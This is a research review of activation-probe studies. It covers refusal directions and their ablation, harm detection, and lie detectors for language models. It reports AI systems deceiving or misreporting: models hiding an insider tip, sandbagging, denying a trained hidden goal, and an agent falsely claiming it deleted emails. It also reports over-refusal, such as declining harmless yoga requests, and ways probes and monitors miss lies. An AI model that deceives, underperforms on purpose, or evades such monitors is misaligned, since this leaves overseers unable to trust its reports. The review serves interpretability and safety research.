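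Most of these directions never became causal by this test, although the paper's subtitle says that representations become readable before they become causal. A smaller replication on two OLMo-2 models had similar but weaker results. But Xun tried only one simple kind of steering, along the probe's own direction, and the measurements were noisier in larger models. The study is therefore better evidence that good reading directions make poor steering directions than that the models didn't use the information.

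Xun's most useful result for predicting behaviour does not depend on steering. Xun also measured how well each model's output distinguished right answers from wrong ones. For the largest model, this AUROC started at 0.524, barely above guessing, although a probe could already read the right answer almost perfectly. The probe's reading would then have been nearly useless for predicting the model's answers. By the end of training the AUROC had reached 0.909, so a probe's reading would have predicted the answers much better, even though steering along the probe's direction still had no detectable effect.

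## Recognising harm and acting on it

Companies train chat models to refuse requests for help with dangerous or illegal acts. Probes can usually detect from a model's activations whether a request is harmful. This reading often predicts whether the model will refuse, simply because models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones. We learn more from the exceptions, which are harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

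### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at several tokens and every layer, then kept the direction that worked best on a separate set of instructions.

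Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

This is good evidence that the direction affects refusal, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. The models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and hardly any of the harmless ones, so the two groups differed both in harmfulness and in whether the model was about to refuse. The direction could represent either, or a mixture.

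Later work also found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals for lack of ability. The directions differed, but steering along any of them affected how often a model refused by a similar amount. The choice of direction mostly changes the style of the refusal. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), steering Gemma-2-9B on prompts about the model itself raised its use of content-safety words from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, and the model still refused.

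### Two readings from one prompt

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harmfulness from refusal by reading activations at two tokens in the prompt. The first was the last token of the user's instruction. The second was the last token before the reply, one of a few fixed tokens that chat software adds to mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins.

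At each place, the researchers found the centre of the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and the centre for harmless requests that it accepted. Then they checked which centre the exceptions tended to be nearer.

| Request | Reading at the end of the instruction | Reading just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Nearer to refused harmful requests | Nearer to accepted harmless requests |
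| Harmless but refused | Nearer to accepted harmless requests | Nearer to refused harmful requests |

The activation at the end of the instruction follows the harmfulness of the request, and the activation a few tokens later follows the model's behaviour. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. The first activation would tend to resemble those for harmless requests, while the second would tend to resemble those for requests the model refuses. In that sense, the model refuses a request that it represents as harmless.

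Predictions of refusal based on the first reading would therefore tend to be wrong about the exceptions. The second reading predicts refusal better, as the compatibility principle would suggest, because it concerns the model's action rather than the content of the request. But it becomes available immediately before the reply, so it gives little warning.

### Steering the judgement and steering the refusal

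Steering along either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone cannot show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a "reply inversion" task. They described a request and asked the model whether it could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A word that usually begins a helpful reply now meant that the request was harmful, and a word associated with refusal meant that it was harmless. Zhao and colleagues give two examples in their conference slides:

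| Request | Answer without steering | Answer after steering for harmfulness | Answer after adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer about the cake, as it should if the direction represents harm. Adding the refusal direction left the model's original answer of "No" unchanged, which is weak evidence of what that direction represents. The request for a bomb is a better test, because adding the refusal direction should have strengthened the answer "Certainly" if the direction represented harm. Instead the model answered "No", so the direction seems to promote words associated with refusing, even when those words mean that the request is harmless.

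Here, however, "No" directly answers the question, and the model has not declined to do anything. So the refusal direction may partly represent certain words rather than the decision to withhold help.

A later attempt to repeat the harmfulness result had mixed success. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) steered two models along a harmfulness direction and reversed 33% of the answers from Qwen2.5-14B and 23% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result failed a stricter test that used a random direction of equal strength as the control. In that test, the harmfulness direction reversed no answers and pushed replies towards "safe".

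The evidence is more consistent that harmfulness and refusal lie along different directions in at least some layers. Their cosine similarity was about 0.1 in Llama 2. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model and found that the harm signal was strongest in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied refusal was largest in the late layers. The absolute cosine similarity between this change and the harm signal never exceeded 0.10.

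### The link differs between models

To examine how much refusal depends on a model's wider moral information, Reblitz-Richardson also copied part of the activation from one request to the other in matched pairs, then measured how far this moved the model towards refusing and towards moral disapproval. In OLMo-3-7B, copying more of the directions that carry moral content increased the effect on moral judgement, up to 66% of the effect of copying everything. The effect on refusal levelled off at about 24%, close to what a single harmfulness direction achieved.

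In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral directions accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. Refusal and judgement were also harder to separate in Llama than in OLMo. Ablating refusal lowered Llama's accuracy at moral judgement from 75% to 60% but barely changed OLMo's.

The OLMo experiment used only 42 pairs, too few to firmly establish the difference between refusal and judgement. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests, so there were few refusals to explain. But the contrast is a reason not to assume that a harm reading that predicts refusal in one model will predict it in another.

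When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning can change whether it refuses. Reblitz-Richardson took seven harmless requests and began GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on each with an analysis that made the request look incriminating. The model refused all seven. A reading of its activations at the end of the prompt could not have predicted these refusals, because the analysis came after that point.

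### Harm scores in less common languages

A model's activations can still represent harm when the model fails to refuse, even without a deliberate attack. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found this in tests of three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages that are common on the web and 43.9% in the least common ones. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the least common languages, so they were not simply refusing at random.

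A direction computed from the common languages separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the models fail to recognise harm in languages they have seen less of.

In less common languages, harmful requests scored higher than harmless ones but lower than harmful requests in languages such as English. An AUROC computed within one language cannot detect this drop because it measures only how the scores are ordered. If a model refuses when the score is high enough, refusals can fall by half while the order stays almost intact.

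Aziz and colleagues tested this by adding the direction back. Doing so restored refusals in many cases, though the direction had to be added more strongly in less common languages. They then built a classifier that adds the direction when a request appears harmful and ablates it when the request appears harmless. They set the threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. Some harmful requests still got through, so a low score is only part of the problem.

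Their "harmfulness" direction comes from the final token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations track whether the model refuses. The direction may therefore mix harmfulness with refusal, which would help explain why ablating it nearly eliminated refusals in one of the models.

A harm reading can be useful even when it does not predict refusal, because a separate system can act on it. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from the activations at the end of the instruction. On one group of attacks against Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content.

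### Training the two directions to move together

Another option is to retrain the model so that recognising harm leads to refusal more reliably. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, did this with a method whose name stands for "harmfulness and refusal coupling". For each harmful prompt, they added this penalty to the training objective:

penalty = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the end of the instruction, and p_ref is the cosine between the refusal direction and the activation just before the reply. For harmful prompts, the penalty is zero once both exceed a margin m. If m were 0.5, a prompt with a p_harm of 0.6 and a p_ref of 0.1 would have a penalty of 0.4, all due to the low p_ref. For harmless prompts, the penalty instead pushes both values down to zero or below.

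Chua and colleagues applied the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply, because a model may register harm only once it has started writing. They also trained the model on examples of refusals, and penalised changes to its replies to harmless prompts.

The table compares the original models with HARC and with ordinary training on the same examples. Attack success is the average over four kinds of attack designed to make a model comply with harmful requests.

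| Model | Training | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal examples only | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Original | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusal examples only | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

HARC cut attack success by more than three-quarters in both models, and average scores on tests of general ability stayed about the same. On a second test of unnecessary refusals, Llama's rate rose from 7.4% to 8.1%, and Qwen's fell from 9.4% to 4.2%.

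It is less clear how much of this comes from the coupling. The penalty treats the harm and refusal readings separately and does not directly reward the refusal reading for tracking the harm reading. The comparison with ordinary training is also imperfect, because ordinary training had no penalty for changing replies to harmless prompts. That penalty alone might account for many of the avoided refusals.

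HARC was least effective against one kind of attack, whose success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. Before training, these prompts had barely registered on either direction, so the training had little harm signal to connect to refusal. Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against attackers who know how it works, and they found that someone able to retrain the model could undo its effect.

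### The triage study

A patient could die if a model recognises a medical danger but doesn't act on it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models flag messages that call for urgent medical attention or other action. They used 400 short patient cases, of which three physicians classed 144 as hazards. The hazards included drug interactions, overdoses, obstetric emergencies and some privacy problems.

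The model had to act as a triage assistant, say whether each message contained a hazard and recommend what to do. A program then searched each reply for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and 40 of the 256 benign cases.

The researchers also trained probes on Qwen's activations to predict the physicians' labels. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982. They treated this as 98.2%, subtracted the 45.1% of hazards that Qwen flagged, and called the difference of 53 percentage points a "knowledge-action gap".

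Other medical researchers use the term for gaps between two kinds of model output, measured without probes, so their results are not evidence about activations. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) uses it for the drop in performance from exam questions to longer clinical conversations. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) applies a similar term to cancer cases where a model's written reasoning mentions the right next step but its final decision leaves it out. This happened in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model.

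### Four attempts to correct the errors

Basu and colleagues tried four ways of making the models act on hazards they had missed. The first used Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through a layer of 33,732 labelled medical concepts that a researcher can turn up or down. It had flagged 51 of the 144 hazards. The other three methods used Qwen:

- *Sparse autoencoder steering* took the 20 features most associated with hazards at layer 14 and fixed them at the levels typical of hazards the model had flagged.
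- *Activation patching* added a direction at layer 22, the difference of means between flagged and missed hazards.
- *Separator steering* added a direction computed in the same way at layer 23. The researchers call it a "truthfulness separator vector", although it separates flagged hazards from missed ones rather than truths from falsehoods.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct flags lost | Same test with random concepts, features or directions |
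|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering (best setting) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Sparse autoencoder steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | Not reported |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | Not reported |
| Separator steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 corrected, 7 lost |
| Separator steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not completed |

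Concept steering did no better than changing concepts at random. Its best setting turned the hazard concepts off, but turning them on should have helped if they determined the model's decisions. Nearly all concept activations in Steerling-8B were close to zero, so the concepts probably had little influence on its replies.

Edits made with the sparse autoencoder changed nothing, even with random features. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edits. This is possible, but a result of exactly zero would also occur if a software error kept the edits from reaching the model. The autoencoder was also a weak tool. The researchers trained it on only about 63,000 tokens, and an average of 1,455 features were active at once, far too many to isolate a concept cleanly.

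The last two methods are almost the same experiment in neighbouring layers, and both helped when the steering was strong. At strength 5, separator steering produced a net gain of ten flags, while steering in a random direction produced a net loss of six. The researchers ran out of computing time before running the random control at strength 10.

Even these gains are hard to interpret, for two reasons. Basu and colleagues report the effects only on hazards, so steering may simply have made the model recommend urgent care more often, including to people who didn't need it. They also tested the directions on the same 144 hazards they used to compute them. The experiments do show that it is difficult to correct the model with these tools, but failed steering is weak evidence about what a model uses, as discussed in the previous section.

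### Testing the 53-point gap

The headline figure is an AUROC minus the share of hazards flagged, but only that share depends on a threshold. A model that ranked every case perfectly but never recommended urgent care would have a "gap" of 100 points, even though its only problem would be its threshold.

The probe and Qwen's yes-or-no answers can be compared by computing an AUROC for both. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is the average of the share of hazards flagged and the share of benign cases not flagged. Qwen's is (0.451 + 0.844) / 2, or 0.65, compared with 0.98 for the probe. The probe was right in 96% of cases and Qwen in 70%. This 26-point gap in accuracy is still large, but it is about half the 53-point gap between the probe's AUROC and the share of hazards Qwen flagged.

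Much of that may come from how the program parsed the replies. It detected "call your doctor" but could miss "contact the patient's healthcare provider", a natural phrase to use because a care coordinator had supposedly shared the message. With a better parser, the share of hazards counted as flagged rose from 45% to 73%, which reduces the headline gap to 25 points even by the original method.

The probe also had the advantage of learning from about 320 labelled cases in each round of testing, whereas the model received only general instructions. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* shows that either adjusting the answer threshold or including four worked examples in the prompt raised the accuracy of the small model that always answered "yes" from 50% to 81%. A fair test of the triage model would therefore include examples in the prompt and compare the probe with the model's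 own output probabilities.

### Where the vignettes came from

The cases also came from two sources, which differed greatly in how many hazards they contained:

| Source | Hazards | Benign cases |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages from patient encounters | 12 | 188 |

A probe could therefore do well by detecting the style of a physician's invented case. If it separated the sources perfectly but used no medical information, it would put 92% of hazards in the "physician" group and 73% of benign cases in the "real" group. Its AUROC would be (0.917 + 0.734) / 2, or about 0.83.

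The obvious check is to calculate the probe's AUROC within each source. Basu and colleagues break down the model's replies by source, but they don't do this for the probe in either the paper or its appendix.

The published numbers still limit how much the source can explain. An AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked the benign case above the hazard in about 1.8% of all pairs of a benign case and a hazard. A physician wrote both cases in 24% of the pairs. Even if every mistake fell among those pairs, the probe would have ranked more than 92% of them correctly. So it must have learned something besides the source, at least for the physician's cases.

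For the real messages, the same calculation guarantees an AUROC of only about 0.70, because such pairs make up just 6% of the total. The true figure could be much higher, but with 12 hazards it would be uncertain anyway. These are also the cases that most resemble actual use, and the model flagged only three of the 12 with the original parser. (Both limits are approximate if the researchers averaged the AUROC over rounds of testing.)

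The probe's score at the first layer measured is another reason to doubt that it reveals medical knowledge in the model. Its AUROC was already 0.964 there, although activations at that layer reflect little more than the individual words. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, by contrast, a probe scored no higher than 0.60 in the early layers and reached about 0.95 only by layer 16, as one would expect if the model had to work out the answer. The triage probe may have learned mainly that words such as "overdose" go with hazards. A text baseline would test this, but Basu and colleagues did not report one.

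### Hazards acted on and hazards missed

The more useful finding comes from the direction used for separator steering, which compares hazards that the model flagged with hazards that it missed. Its labels therefore depend only on the model's reply, whereas the main probe compares hazards with benign cases. The direction separated flagged from missed hazards with an AUROC of 0.814 (95% confidence interval 0.738 to 0.887).

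Its cosine similarity with the hazard direction was 0.50, so a quarter of its squared length lies along that direction. If the result is sound, most of the difference between hazards the model will flag and hazards it will miss comes from something other than how hazardous the case appears. A monitor that reads only the hazard direction would then detect dangerous cases well but predict poorly which of them the model will mishandle.

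The same pattern appeared in the refusal experiments, where the reading that followed behaviour differed from the one that followed harm.

The triage result needs a better test, however, because Basu and colleagues describe no held-out cases for the second direction, and a direction computed from 144 cases will partly fit their random differences. For instance, if the activations varied equally along 50 independent dimensions, a direction computed this way would separate the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.80 even if the groups did not really differ. Steering along the direction at strength 5 beat steering along a random one, which is stronger evidence that the direction is real.

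The labels are also doubtful. The better parser counted 105 hazards as flagged instead of 65, so if it kept all the original flags, 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards were not missed. The second direction may partly separate replies containing "your doctor" from replies containing "the patient's provider". Each label also came from a single reply, which is a noisy measure of what the model tends to do.

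A more convincing study would sample many replies to each of a new set of hazards, score them with the better parser and test whether the direction predicts how often the model flags each hazard. The direction would also need to predict this better than a text baseline, since some hazards are easier to notice than others. A direction that did both would be a prediction feature in Kortukov and colleagues' sense, whereas the 0.982 probe detects hazards in the text.

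## Probes for lying

A lie may leave no trace in the text, unlike an overdose mentioned in a patient's message. A model that trades on inside information and then attributes the trade to market trends can give the same explanation as one that did follow the market. Activations might help detect the lie, because the model may represent the fact it is hiding.

### From simple facts to insider trading

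Much of the recent work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B using two kinds of text.

For the first, a user asked the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, and the researchers inserted the same true statement as the reply both times, for example that the blue whale is the largest animal. They left out the last five tokens, so the sentence could still have ended truthfully or falsely at every point the probe read. None of these examples contains a lie. For the second, the model played characters with a reason to lie, such as a student explaining a late assignment, and the probe learned to separate honest replies from deceptive ones.

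The researchers then tested the probes on replies that the model wrote itself. The probe trained on instructions ranked them very well:

| Setting | What counted as deception | Deceptive and honest replies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Lying in character | 203 and 84 | 0.964 |
| Trading report | Leaving the inside tip out of a report to the manager | 336 and 669 | 0.999 |
| Manager's follow-up | Denying the tip when asked directly | 630 and 24 | 0.974 |
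| Sandbagging | Deliberately failing questions about dangerous science | 420 and 511 | 0.983 |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also set a threshold meant to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests, and reported that the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, later found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the ordinary replies, although the original paper describes averaging the scores within each reply first. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive replies. The original threshold must therefore have been low enough to flag more than 1% of ordinary replies.

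Ordinary requests were also an easy comparison. The probe scored many honest replies in the test settings above the threshold, probably because it responds partly to situations where deception is an option. In one role-play, an employee admitted exaggerating their part in a project, and the probe scored the confession as more deceptive than almost every reply to an ordinary request. The probe also missed some lies because it averaged its scores over the whole reply, so a polite apology at the start could offset the high scores on the false excuse that followed.

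The results were also fragile. When the probe read activations two layers later, it caught almost none of the insider-trading lies, though it could still rank the replies fairly well by how deceptive they were. Most of the deception was blatant, and GPT-4o, reading the full transcripts, detected it about as well as the probe did.

### False statements, lies and deception

Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If it is mistaken, the statement is merely false. If it answers "Canberra" whenever nothing is at stake, it has probably said something it believes to be false, which is what most of these researchers mean by a lie. But if the user asked for a story and the model is voicing a confused tourist, it isn't trying to mislead anyone. Deception requires an intention to give someone a false belief, but it doesn't require a false statement. In the trading report, the model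 can deceive the manager just by leaving out the tip.

A probe that detects one of these may miss another, so it matters which one a study's labels mark. Belief is especially hard to label. As Cooney and colleagues point out, a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned the answer as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A probe that fails on such a model may therefore have failed because the model wasn't lying.

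Building reliable tests for lie detection is partly circular. Researchers must first prove that a model believes something other than what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection, so they can only use lies that some method can detect.

### No single probe for deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B using the same recipe of honest and dishonest instructions. They varied the facts, the layer, the tokens and the wording of the instructions. The wording accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%.

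They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets:

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original honest and dishonest instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset | 0.797 |

The largest gain came on a dataset where the model is under pressure to contradict facts it has learned. The original probe scored 0.374 on this dataset, which is worse than guessing, and the probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697.

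The 0.797 average is inflated, because picking the best of 16 probes after seeing the results would raise it even if the probes differed only by chance. But the differences are partly real. The probe that scored best on one half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain information that separates honest from deceptive replies, although some of it may reflect quirks of each dataset. This information is hard to find without labelled examples of the particular kind of lie, and nobody will have those for a new kind.

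### Falsehoods in character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for what the probes might be tracking instead of truth. They asked three models factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The result was 8,916 responses.

Of eight earlier probes, most separated the true answers from the false ones reasonably well. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers then placed both answers after the same character prompt. They also built tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the compliance test, for instance, the model must answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets,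 and the probe compares "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, where a score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rate falsehoods as more truthful than true answers:

| What the probe trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
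| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Some of the probes seem to have learned to detect whether the model was following its instructions. Models usually have instructions to be honest or no instruction to lie, so a model that follows its instructions normally also tells the truth.

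The new probe was trained on true and false statements, plus questions where the system prompt told the model to answer wrongly. Its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising because its training data was designed to separate truth from compliance. The 0.976 is more impressive because the training data contained no such characters. But there are probably other confounders. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the researchers' confounder tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

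Whether the older probes failed depends on what they were supposed to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its default assistant role. This definition makes sense for protecting users from false information. But a model playing a flat-earther on request has no obvious intention to deceive, so a probe for deceptive intent could reasonably give its answers a low score.

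### Evidence in the text

A lie probe can also succeed by detecting words that give the lie away, such as a system prompt that tells the model to underperform. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) reported that filtering out such evidence, including the model's written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias.

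The researchers also trained models to behave in these ways without ever putting the behavior into words. Probes scored 0.51 on the sandbagging model, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test, and 0.58 on the biased model, compared with 0.74. The score on the sandbagging model may be near chance because the probe depends on the model putting its behavior into words, or because the trained model does not represent what it is doing. Cooney and colleagues quote the makers of another group of sandbagging models, who thought their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

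*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop in performance for probes for malicious intent, a related target. Removing the most predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe that had merely lost its evidence would fall to about 0.5, so this nearly complete reversal may mean that the edited texts contained misleading clues of their own.

### Reading someone else's report

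*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) studied agents that carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as clearing an inbox or returning a purchase. The researchers added pressure, such as a notice from an authority or a limit on searches. A language-model judge then compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread. Among runs with a clear verdict, the share judged deceptive ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

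Outsiders cannot read Gemini's activations, so Zhang and colleagues fed its transcripts to an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979.

GLM was processing a report that Gemini had already written, so this probe can detect at most how GLM represents that report, including whether the report contradicts the earlier record. It cannot detect Gemini's intentions, which would have been in a different network. The judge's labels also mark misleading reports, whatever the agent intended. The natural comparison for this probe is therefore a monitor that reads the transcript, since it has the same evidence.

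Despite its high AUROC, the probe was a poor alarm at strict thresholds:

| False-positive rate on harmless turns | False reports caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

A few harmless turns with high scores can push a strict threshold above the scores of most lies. The 18.9% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 37 cases, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 10% to 35%. The false-positive rate is per turn, and the agents averaged 16 turns per task, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be higher. That would be a serious problem when lies are rare.

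### The same denial, true and false

The best way to rule out evidence in the text is to compare a lie with a true statement in the same words. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) makes this comparison using answers to hazardous science questions. Llama-3.3-70B replied "I do not know the answer" to 78 questions whose answers it had shown it knew and to 112 whose answers it didn't.

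Al Zami and colleagues built a direction from 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After each question they inserted the same denials of knowledge, which were lies for the first set and honest for the second. The direction separated lies from honest denials in two of four models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. Because the lies and honest denials answered different questions, the separation could still partly reflect differences in the text. Across their wider tests, none of the six detectors they compared caught half the lies on any model when thresholds were set to flag 1% of a dataset's honest answers.

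*Telling FIBS* has the strongest positive result. It trained a model to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, whenever a business customer asked about renting computer chips, and to deny having any such goal. When asked about the goal, this model and another one both denied it, but only the Bird Labs model was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, so that the transcripts had the same structure, a probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

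The probe had been trained on 163,016 other transcripts, where earlier text usually showed whether a statement was false. After each denial, the researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

The two models have different weights, so the probe could have picked up some other difference between them. A second test makes this less likely. The researchers had trained the Bird Labs model to behave normally with free-tier customers, and only one line of the system prompt identified the customer's tier. When the model denied the goal to free-tier customers, the probe flagged 2% of the denials. The same weights therefore produced very different readings, depending on whether the model was pursuing the goal. The separation wasn't perfect, since the free-tier denials still scored somewhat higher than the model's honest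 answers about other goals (AUROC 0.745).

### Why earlier probes did worse

Cooney and colleagues had tested probes on models of the same kind a few months earlier, with much worse results. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something and deny it. One version, for instance, assumed that every user was a woman. It used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. The hidden belief appeared in the models' written reasoning, which is reasonable evidence that the denials were lies.

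The instruction-trained probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested, but only 0.52, close to guessing, on models trained to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and on honest answers. A new probe, which read the model's answer to "Did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Part of the problem was the threshold, which came from ordinary requests. Both probes still had a median AUROC of 0.75, so they could rank lies above honest answers moderately well.

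A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected models that stated their beliefs in that reasoning.

*Telling FIBS* reused seven of these models. Its probe usually did better than the "Did you lie?" probe:

| Hidden behaviour | AUROC of the "Did you lie?" probe | AUROC of the *FIBS* probe |
|---|---|---|
| Four behaviours from an auditing benchmark, such as inventing citations | about 0.74 | 0.91 |
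| Assuming the user's gender | about 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Sandbagging in maths | about 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The earlier probe was trained on answers about which country a city is in, and it read one layer at one token. The newer one was trained on 28 families of transcripts and read six layers at every token of the final exchange. Both changes may have helped. Simple single-layer probes trained on the new data had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. Judging by the best layer, the larger probe accounts for a little under half of the improvement. The rest could come from the training data or from other differences, such as the choice of honest answers for comparison.

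The newer probe's scores in this table are also inflated, because the reasoning that stated the hidden goal was still in the context. When the researchers removed that reasoning and added their follow-up question, the median score for the seven models was about 0.90. That is still well above 0.75, but the probe would miss many lies in practice. At a false-positive rate of 2%, it caught 5% to 50% of the lies from these models, compared with 94% of those from the Bird Labs model.

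The maths sandbagger was the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.63. This rose to 0.93 when the previous turn showed the model getting a maths question wrong. The researchers suggest that the example made the model aware of its hidden behaviour. The example also put a wrong answer in the transcript just before the model denied underperforming, so the improvement could come from the text rather than from that awareness.

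Asking the model whether it lied may work as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and measured how much more probability it gave to "No" than to "Yes". Across all eight models, this self-report had a median AUROC of 0.91, the same as the probe's. Even a model that denies its goal in its response can give "No" a higher probability when it is lying than when it is honest, and measuring this doesn't require access to its activations.

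The probe did outperform self-report on politically sensitive questions, where models developed in China sometimes repeat official falsehoods. It scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, while self-report ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models. However, the researchers kept only answers that a judge rated as clearly deceptive or fully truthful, which excluded at least 81% of each model's answers. The truthful answers also came from as few as two questions, so the probe may have partly detected the topic rather than deception.

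### From detecting a lie to predicting one

Nearly all of these probes read a statement the model has already made, or its answer to a later question about that statement. They rely on what Kortukov and colleagues call detection features. A monitor could still use these probes to stop a false report before it reached the user, but they would be little help in predicting whether the model would lie on the next task.

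Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe comes closest to giving advance warning of deception. In some trading transcripts, it gave high scores before the model had written anything openly deceptive. But by then the model had often described its plan to mislead in its reasoning, so a person reading that reasoning would have had the same warning. As with the triage model, a better test would check whether a reading taken before the reply predicts the rate of lying better than the prompt alone does.

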